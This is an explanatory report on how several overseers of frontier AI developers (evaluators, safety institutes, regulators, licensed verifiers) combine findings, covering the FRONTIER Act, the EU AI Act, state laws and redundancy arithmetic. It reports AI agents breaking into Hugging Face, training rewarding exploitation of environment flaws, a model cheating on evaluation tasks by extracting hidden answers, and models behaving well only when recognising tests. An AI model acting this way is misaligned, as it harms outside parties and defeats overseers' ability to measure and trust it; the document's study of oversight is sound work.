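# Several overseers for one frontier AI developer: how their judgments are combined and how leniency wins or is prevented

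## Who assesses a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Outsiders also test the models, some by invitation and some with legal authority. The word "overseer" covers both assessors and regulators. An assessor is any body outside the developer that examines its models or practices and reports a finding. A regulator is a public body with legal power to make the developer act.

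A large developer usually has several overseers at once. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on safety, asked OpenAI about outside testing before release. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and private groups, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research. These bodies differ considerably in what they can see and what they can do about it, as a recent incident shows.

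### One incident, several examiners

In July 2026 AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to download. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the core attack to July 8 and its peak to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data, and did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

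OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike as an adviser, to check its key findings and suggest fixes. It also let METR investigate, on terms that are public. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a team of three, one of them from the safety group Redwood Research, who worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They took no payment. They looked mostly at the agents' behaviour between July 7 and 13. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs.

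OpenAI's own investigators found that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In some cases, models had earned rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment. The earlier training incidents were out of scope for METR's outside check, so it seems not to have reached that explanation.

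After the Hugging Face hack, fifteen state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, also told OpenAI in August to preserve every record, according to Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Alabama's office sent a subpoena later that month. California opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company for details about model security, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California sued on November 16, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

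METR had technical skill and six days inside the company, but no power to compel it to do anything. The attorneys general could demand documents and go to court, but they acted only after the damage was done. CrowdStrike worked for the company. No one was responsible for combining their findings.

### The kinds of overseer

Most outside testing happens at the developer's invitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out that company's terms. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. Assessors may get early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's written reasoning ("chain of thought"). In return, they sign non-disclosure agreements and submit publications for OpenAI's written approval. Under the contract excerpts the company released, anything an assessor discovers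 by using an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the company also wants assessors to allow time for problems to be fixed before publication.

Large commercial firms have begun to enter this business. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

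Non-profit evaluators work under many of the same constraints, but developers don't pay them a fee. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It has also assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. To assess an unreleased model, METR needs the developer's consent, which comes with conditions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

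During 2026 several evaluators pressed AI developers to let them work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and that an outsider with a copy of the model cannot see how the company monitors it or what procedures it follows.

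Anthropic and OpenAI have both now let evaluators in, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six unpaid weeks on site. OpenAI approves the individuals and decides on each request for more access. Transluce controls its own report, but it may publish nothing about internal-only models, and OpenAI may request redactions. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce wrote that this is not employee-level access, and researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it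 won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

Giving an assessor more access does not mean that the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

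AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They are publicly funded and can bring in national security expertise that private groups lack. They have mostly relied on developers' cooperation to test models before release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name, describes testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days. If the results are worrying, the institute moves to manual work lasting one or two weeks, and then to expert probing and human trials lasting several weeks. The institute judged the science "too nascent" to certify any system as safe. Most of these institutes also lack the power to stop a release.

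Regulators can compel a developer to act or ask a court to do so. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, and can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its availability in the EU. A state attorney general can subpoena records and sue, but must persuade a judge to forbid anything.

The last kind of assessor is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to judge whether a developer meets a safety standard. The developer usually picks an IVO from the licensed list and pays its fee. An IVO could issue certifications, which AISI declined to do, but licensing it would not make the science of safety assessment more mature.

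| Overseer | Who pays | Who chooses it | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluators (Accenture, expert panels) | Usually the developer | The developer | Whatever the contract grants | Advise |
| Non-profit evaluators (METR, Transluce) | Not the developer, which supplies access and computing | The developer, for unreleased models; the evaluator, for public ones | From remote use of a model to work on site | Advise; publish within agreed limits |
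| Government institutes (AISI, CAISI) | Taxpayers | The government; the developer agrees to early testing | Unreleased models, mostly by agreement | Advise |
| Regulators (EU AI Office, state attorneys general) | Taxpayers | The law | What they can compel | Forbid, directly or through a court |
| Licensed private verifiers (IVOs) | The developer, in the usual design | The developer, from a licensed list | What the licensing scheme requires | Certify |

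### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may re-run the developer's tests, review whether they measure what they are supposed to, or go through the whole argument from test results to the claim that a model is safe. OpenAI used such a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that, so assessors examined the methods and results instead. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. The Forum acknowledges that someone who reviews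 only the design of a test will not notice that the developer ran it badly, and that safety documents describe the intended system, which may not be the one in operation.

When the purpose is robustness, assessors use their own methods. They may run their own tests of a model's abilities, or attack its safeguards as a criminal would. This work requires more hands-on access than confirmation does. It can reveal a danger that the developer never thought to test for, but the quality of the methods varies and, according to the Forum, few people can do the work well.

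Supplementation is extra help with the developer's own assessment. OpenAI asked a panel of biology experts to try scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that refuse nothing, and to score how much the model would help a novice. The experts supplied useful evidence for OpenAI's assessment but did not audit it. A long list of outside contributors to a release may therefore include few who checked the developer's conclusions.

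The Frontier Model Forum lets the developer choose the assessment's function and recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred researchers and practitioners called for nearly the opposite, access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. The Frontier Model Forum's members would have to give that access, so its preference for minimal disclosure may partly reflect their own interests.

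### What a finding contains

An assessor's "finding" can be a measurement of what a model did under given conditions, a judgment that the model is above or below some level of danger, or a recommendation, such as not to release the model.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far a measurement and a risk judgment can come apart. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored the cheating:

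- If cheating counts as failure, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it exceeds 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR considered none of these numbers robust, but it was willing to say that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this firmer judgment partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR's published summary contains no advice on whether to release the model.

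Two assessors who agreed on everything Sol did could still have published figures that differed by a factor of more than twenty if they had scored its cheating differently. Disagreements over measurement often arise this way, and comparing the set-ups or rerunning the test usually resolves them.

A disagreement over a risk judgment is harder to settle, because the parties may accept the same data and differ on what it implies or where a threshold lies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a mild example. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. More testing might not resolve that disagreement, since it is partly about what the threshold means.

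Two assessors may agree on the probability of a disaster and still make different recommendations, because one thinks the model's benefits justify the risk. More data will not resolve this disagreement. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a testing laboratory has no special authority on that question.

### Misses, false alarms and conflicting findings

An assessor who must pass or fail a model can make two kinds of error. A miss is passing a model whose risk is unacceptable, and a false alarm is failing one whose risk is acceptable. Suppose the assessor gives every model a virology test and fails any that scores above 50 out of 100. Model A scores 45 and passes, but the testers had only a few days and used simple prompts. Passing it is a miss, because a patient user could get dangerous help from it. Model B scores 60 and fails, but it did well only because it had seen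 many of the questions in training. Failing it is a false alarm, because it is of little use in a laboratory.

Both errors are realistic. AISI acknowledged that its methods were still a long way from drawing out everything a well-motivated user could get from a model. It also warned that evaluators can overrate a model if they use the same tasks to draw out its abilities and to score them. Only a better test reduces both errors, because moving the pass mark reduces one and increases the other. A pass mark of 40 stops model A but also stops more of the harmless models like B, while a pass mark of 65 clears B but lets through more models like A.

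The two kinds of error also harm different people. The public bears much of the harm from a miss, while a false alarm reduces the developer's sales and deprives its customers of a useful product. Even a developer that is sincere about safety therefore has a standing reason to prefer assessors who err towards passing.

Suppose three assessors examine model A, and two fail it while one passes it. If the developer invited all three, it decides the outcome. It chose the assessors, may have a say in what they publish, and makes the release decision itself. It can cite the pass and describe the other findings as useful feedback. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.

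The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want companies to embed several organisations and encourage them to publish where their conclusions differ. That would let outsiders see the disagreement, but it would not settle whose finding decides whether the model is released, or stop the developer from inviting back only the assessor who passed the model.

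## How laws divide the work among several overseers

When a developer invites its own assessors, nobody outside the company is required to combine their findings. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have begun to give parts of that job to public officials. Their laws and bills differ on who picks the assessor, who receives the report and who decides when overseers disagree.

The most detailed scheme is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that would require the largest developers to have two outside examiners at once. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight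 bill introduced in House* (2026).

The bill is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for the committee to take up the bill in September and to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. Trahan (2026), a cosponsor, wrote on December 1 in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that she was updating the text. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The details that follow come from the July text and may well change.

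### Two examiners with different questions

Under the bill, a company's duties grow with its size. A "large frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Over the previous three years, it has also taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire an auditor every year, and it must retain an independent verification organization, or IVO.

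Under the bill, officials may raise these thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

Both examiners start from the safety framework that every large developer must publish, which explains how the company identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. The IVO judges whether the framework, and the company's practices more generally, are good enough. If a framework calls for one week of testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, and the company tests for a week, the auditor can report that it complied, while the IVO may conclude that a week is far too short. Government regulations would limit how weak a framework could be by setting minimum requirements.

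The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The definition also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

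The bill also defines "good enough": the company's precautions must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is an odd standard for a safety inspector to apply, because an IVO would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. The bill gives no method for this, so two competent IVOs could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the precautions are good enough.

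### One assessment from start to finish

An IVO needs a licence before it can assess anyone. The licence comes from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. The applicant submits a plan that describes its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will recommend and check corrections, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels may advise on granting and revoking licences.

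The developer then hires a licensed IVO and must give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. An IVO would have a legal right to see what it needs, whereas METR and Transluce have to negotiate for access.

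The IVO decides how often to report, but it must report at least every six months. Suppose it reports on March 1 that the company's monitoring of internal models is too weak.

- On March 1 the report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company has no chance to edit the government's copy.
- By March 15, 14 days later, the developer must tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections.
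- Within seven days of getting that answer, so by March 22 at the latest, the IVO must give a signed opinion on whether the developer's actions are adequate.
- By March 31, 30 days after the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the key findings that includes the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The Under Secretary therefore receives the IVO's full report a month before the developer's summary. The summary adds the IVO's verdict on the developer's response.

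Between reports, the IVO must also send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days of learning something that invalidates an earlier favourable finding, such as a new ability in a model. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has another seven to assess the response. The Under Secretary must receive both the response and the assessment within 21 days of the developer receiving the report.

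The auditor's report reaches officials more slowly because it goes first to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send them that version. The bill is unclear about what the government may see after that. One provision gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted audit report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

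The weak point in the IVO's timetable comes after March 22. If the IVO judges the company's response inadequate, the bill does not itself require the company to do more. It requires the Under Secretary to write regulations on the "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could close the gap or leave much of it open. The bill's fines of up to $1 million per violation per day are for failing to retain an IVO, denying it access, missing the reporting steps or misrepresenting facts to the government. A developer that answered every recommendation on time but rejected the expensive ones might therefore owe nothing. Trahan's planned revision would let the government order specific corrections, or pause a model, when a developer fails to mitigate catastrophic risk adequately.

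### The officials above the IVO

The Under Secretary has two main ways to challenge an IVO's finding. One is to require, at any time, that a developer obtain an extra assessment or that a licensed IVO produce a report, to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The same power covers checks on whether the developer carried out corrections, and reviews after an incident or a substantial change to a model. The bill has no other provision for a second opinion on the same question. It does not require a different IVO to do the repeat assessment, and it has no rule for which finding prevails if the two differ.

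The Under Secretary can also revoke an IVO's licence on grounds that include a misleading plan, failure to follow the plan, loss of independence and obsolete methods. An IVO must also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard, unless it shows that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make.

That last ground gives IVOs a reason to be strict, because an IVO can lose its licence for a miss, while the bill lists no penalty for a false alarm. It may also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make their reports less useful to officials trying to find the serious ones. But the developer chooses the IVO, so an IVO known for strictness could lose customers. Which incentive is stronger would depend largely on how often the Under Secretary revokes licences.

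The Commerce Secretary decides whether to act on urgent dangers. If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The referral does not stop anything by itself, and the Secretary may decline to act on it. The Secretary may also act without a referral.

If the Secretary does act, the process has two stages. Based on a preliminary determination, the Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip both if the danger is too close to allow them. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary, or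 a hearing officer the Secretary designates, also conducts that hearing.

A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates one faces up to ten years in prison.

The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making a finding but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. Courts may not review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional claims, and may set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A judge would not rerun the tests or choose between competing assessors. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground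 of imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary's power to halt a model therefore depends on the meaning of "imminent", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". If this means that disaster must be close, the Secretary could not halt a model that an IVO considers unacceptable but not immediately dangerous. If it means only that a foreseeable and material risk must exist now, even if the harm might be years away, the Secretary alone would have power over almost any model that fails the IVO's standard.

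### Independence and legal protection

The bill's rules on conflicts of interest are more specific for auditors than for IVOs. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results. The auditor's report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it.

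For IVOs, the House of Representatives text leaves most of this to regulations. The regulations must require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue, and to audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The lead assessor must certify that the IVO is free from conflicts as the regulations define them. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, is also to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence.

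A licensed IVO would have broad immunity from lawsuits if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and official guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. A company could not recover its financial losses from the IVO, even if the IVO had acted dishonestly.

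Some immunity may be reasonable, because a single catastrophe could produce claims far larger than an assessor's assets, and few competent firms might take the work without protection. But immunity removes one of the usual penalties for carelessness. The bill forbids an IVO from making knowing misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so. An IVO would therefore be disciplined mainly through its licence, which requires the Under Secretary to notice the failure and act on it. The annual auditor gets no comparable immunity.

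### State attorneys general and state laws

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, IVO reports and referrals. Those who opted in would receive a report within days if a company believed it had lost control of a model. They could also ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they considered too broad, but only federal officials would have an express right to see an unredacted IVO report on request.

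An IVO may refer violations to these state officials as well as to the US Attorney General. The states can sue for fines and court orders, so they can act if the federal government does not. However, the US Attorney General can intervene in a state's case, and a federal lawsuit over the same violations blocks or suspends the state one.

In return for this role, the states would lose much of their power to make their own rules. The bill would bar them from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how others use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

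The earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override in the July bill has no end date. It is unclear whether the word "new" protects obligations that states imposed before the bill passed. The words "adopt or enforce" suggest that existing laws would be overridden too, but a court might have to decide. The bar would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, while the first federal audits would not be due for a year. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days allowed to write the licensing rules, developers would not have to retain an IVO until at least 18 months after enactment.

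### What the bill leaves open

A developer picks its own auditor and its own IVO. The July text does not limit how long an IVO may serve a developer or restrict the developer's freedom to replace it after a critical report, though regulations might do either. Because the IVO's reports go straight to the government, a developer could not hide a critical report by dismissing the IVO that wrote it, but it could still avoid the strictest IVOs from the start.

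The bill also has no rule for disagreements between the auditor and the IVO. They could easily disagree because both assess whether the developer follows its framework, though their main questions differ. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework, and the developer's 30-day summary must include the IVO's own determination of whether the developer conforms to it.

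Suppose the framework calls for "adequate" monitoring of internal models. The auditor checks that a monitoring system exists and reports compliance. The IVO finds that the system misses half of the dangerous behaviour and reports that the developer does not conform. The developer must publish both reports with redactions, and can advertise the auditor's. The bill's section on cumulative obligations requires the developer to meet both sets of duties but does not rank the findings.

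The Under Secretary could respond by ordering another assessment to check the IVO's finding. The US Attorney General could sue the company for breaching its framework, which would put the question to a judge. Neither has to act, so the disagreement could stand. The auditor may well know about the disagreement, since the bill entitles auditors to unredacted versions of everything a developer publishes under the law, including IVO reports. This access helps the auditor spot problems, but it also makes it easy to copy the IVO's conclusions. The bill does not expressly require the auditor and the IVO to be different organisations.

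### The European Union

The EU AI Act, which is already law, relies less on private verifiers. It requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the European Commission endorsed.

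Signatories of the Code agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, and when the developer searches for qualified evaluators but finds none. The second exception could matter a good deal because so few capable evaluators are available. The developer picks the evaluators and gives their available reports to the Commission's AI Office, along with its own account of the model's risks.

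Two other provisions of the Act let people the developer did not choose examine its work. The Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has received is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk.

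If the developer's chosen evaluator passes a model and the scientific panel raises an alert, neither finding binds the AI Office. The office can gather more evidence, and the Commission then decides whether to require changes or restrict the model. The developer can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. The American bill depends more heavily on the private assessor, because outside an emergency the Under Secretary checks a finding by ordering the developer or an IVO to produce another one.

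The EU's arrangement specifies who decides, but not how much weight the AI Office should give each expert. It also depends on the AI Office having enough skilled staff to recognise when a developer's evaluator has missed something.

### The American states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, disclose the results of their risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue developers that break the law. SB 53 does not require an outside assessor. A developer that uses several may choose all of them, and no official is responsible for reconciling their findings.

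New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. It too does not require an outside audit. Parts of the federal bill, including the published framework and the disclosure of outside involvement, closely resemble these laws.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mintz (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits nationwide, but it would also directly limit state laws on outside audits, which could stop Illinois from enforcing its own audit requirement.

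Other states have considered a more voluntary model, in which a private body certifies a developer and the certificate helps the developer if it is later sued. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have worked this way. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers that met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general would have gained a shield from liability for harm. Accounts of the bill differ because its text changed considerably, and early versions called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". California has not abandoned the idea of approving assessors. Trahan wrote in December that the state would soon certify independent evaluators who work with frontier developers.

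Connecticut has enacted a version of the certification model. In a multi-year pilot, its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. Virginia has so far only directed a state commission to study the idea.

Supporters of these schemes expect competition between private verifiers to produce better and more current standards than a government agency could write. AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the bodies that certify them, and proposes mandatory liability insurance instead.

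Certification schemes also handle disagreements between overseers differently from the FRONTIER Act. The main benefit of certification is an advantage in a lawsuit, so a disagreement between two IVOs might not matter until someone has suffered harm and sued. A judge or jury would then have to decide how much weight to give the certificate, years after the release. The threat of such a lawsuit could still make a developer more careful beforehand, but less so if the certificate weakens that threat.

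| Scheme | Who picks the assessor | Who receives the finding | Who settles a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: annual auditor | The developer | The developer first, then officials and the public with redactions | No set rule; a court, if the government sues |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO | The developer, from licensed bodies | The Under Secretary and the developer together; the public with redactions | The Under Secretary can order a repeat; the Commerce Secretary decides on emergency orders |
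| EU Code of Practice: outside evaluators | The developer | The developer, which supplies available reports to the AI Office | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| EU AI Act: official evaluation | The AI Office | The AI Office | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer, if it uses one | The public, through the developer's disclosures | No set rule; a court, if the state sues |
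| California's SB 813 (failed) | The developer, from accredited bodies | The developer, as a certificate to use in court | The court that hears a claim for harm |
| Connecticut's pilot | Typically the developer, from up to five approved IVOs | The developer, as a certificate to use in court | The court that hears a claim for harm |

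## What a second assessor adds, and when it adds little

A second assessor may catch a danger that the first one misses. Suppose two assessors each pass one dangerous model in five. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the odds of a mistake by the other, both will pass the same dangerous model one time in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). A third independent assessor with the same error rate would cut that to one in 125.

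The political scientist Martin Landau applied this reasoning to government in 1969, when administrators tended to see overlapping agencies as waste. Engineers had learned to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by including spares. Landau thought public bodies could do the same at a reasonable price, because it takes only "arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability" (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022).

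Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, later argued that an organisation with no spare people or units is fragile, since one failure can endanger all of it. They wanted organisations to work out which failures would be devastating and add backups there rather than duplicating everything, as Boeing did when it gave the 747 three inertial navigation systems. By that logic, a second opinion on whether a model can help make a biological weapon is worth more than one on whether it refuses harmless questions too readily.

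The benefit also depends on what happens when the assessors disagree. The figure of one in 25 applies only if a single failing verdict stops the model. If a single passing verdict is enough to release it, adding a second assessor raises the chance that the dangerous model gets through from 20% to 36%, because the developer has another opportunity to receive a mistaken pass.

Stopping a model whenever either assessor fails it also stops more harmless models. If each assessor independently fails one harmless model in ten, about 19% of harmless models will fail at least one assessment. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and used it to study NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle.

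### When assessors make the same mistakes

Two AI assessors may use the same test questions, prompt the model in the same unimaginative way, or hire people who trained together. Their errors will then tend to coincide. This tendency, called dependence, can remove most of the benefit of a second assessor.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed how much it removes. In the simplest case, *n* equally accurate assessors estimate the same quantity, and someone averages their estimates. Call the variance of one assessor's error *v*. If the errors are independent, the average has a variance of *v*/*n*, so it becomes steadily more precise as assessors join. If every pair of assessors has errors with a correlation of *r*, the variance is instead *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting this equal to the variance for some number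 of independent assessors gives the effective number:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With five assessors and a correlation *r* of 0.5, the effective number of independent assessors is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.67. As the number of assessors grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at that correlation even a thousand assessors are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

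| Correlation of errors | 2 assessors | 5 assessors | 10 assessors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

This formula is for numerical estimates, such as the length of task a model can complete. Pass-or-fail verdicts need a slightly different calculation. If each assessor misses a dangerous model with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). For the two assessors who each miss one dangerous model in five, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of a joint miss from 4% to 12%. The second assessor then catches only two-fifths of the dangerous models the first one misses, instead of four-fifths.

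In both formulas, *r* is the correlation between the assessors' errors, which is different from how often they agree. Two excellent assessors would agree nearly all the time because both would be right. Estimating *r* requires knowing when each assessor was wrong, and for the gravest AI risks we may find that out only after a disaster, if at all.

### How often errors coincide

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when some proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together and taking the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from a single specification, and the researchers ran them through a million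 tests. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict.

Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately. One plausible reason for the result is that some cases are hard for everybody, so teams fail on the same ones even when they work separately. An AI model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would be such a case, because it could fool every assessor whose tests are recognisable, even if the assessors worked separately.

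The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli added, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot establish independence at the very high reliability life-critical systems need, because failures are then too rare to count in any feasible amount of testing. AI assessment has a similar difficulty, since there have been few, if any, known catastrophic models in which to count the dangers that both assessors missed.

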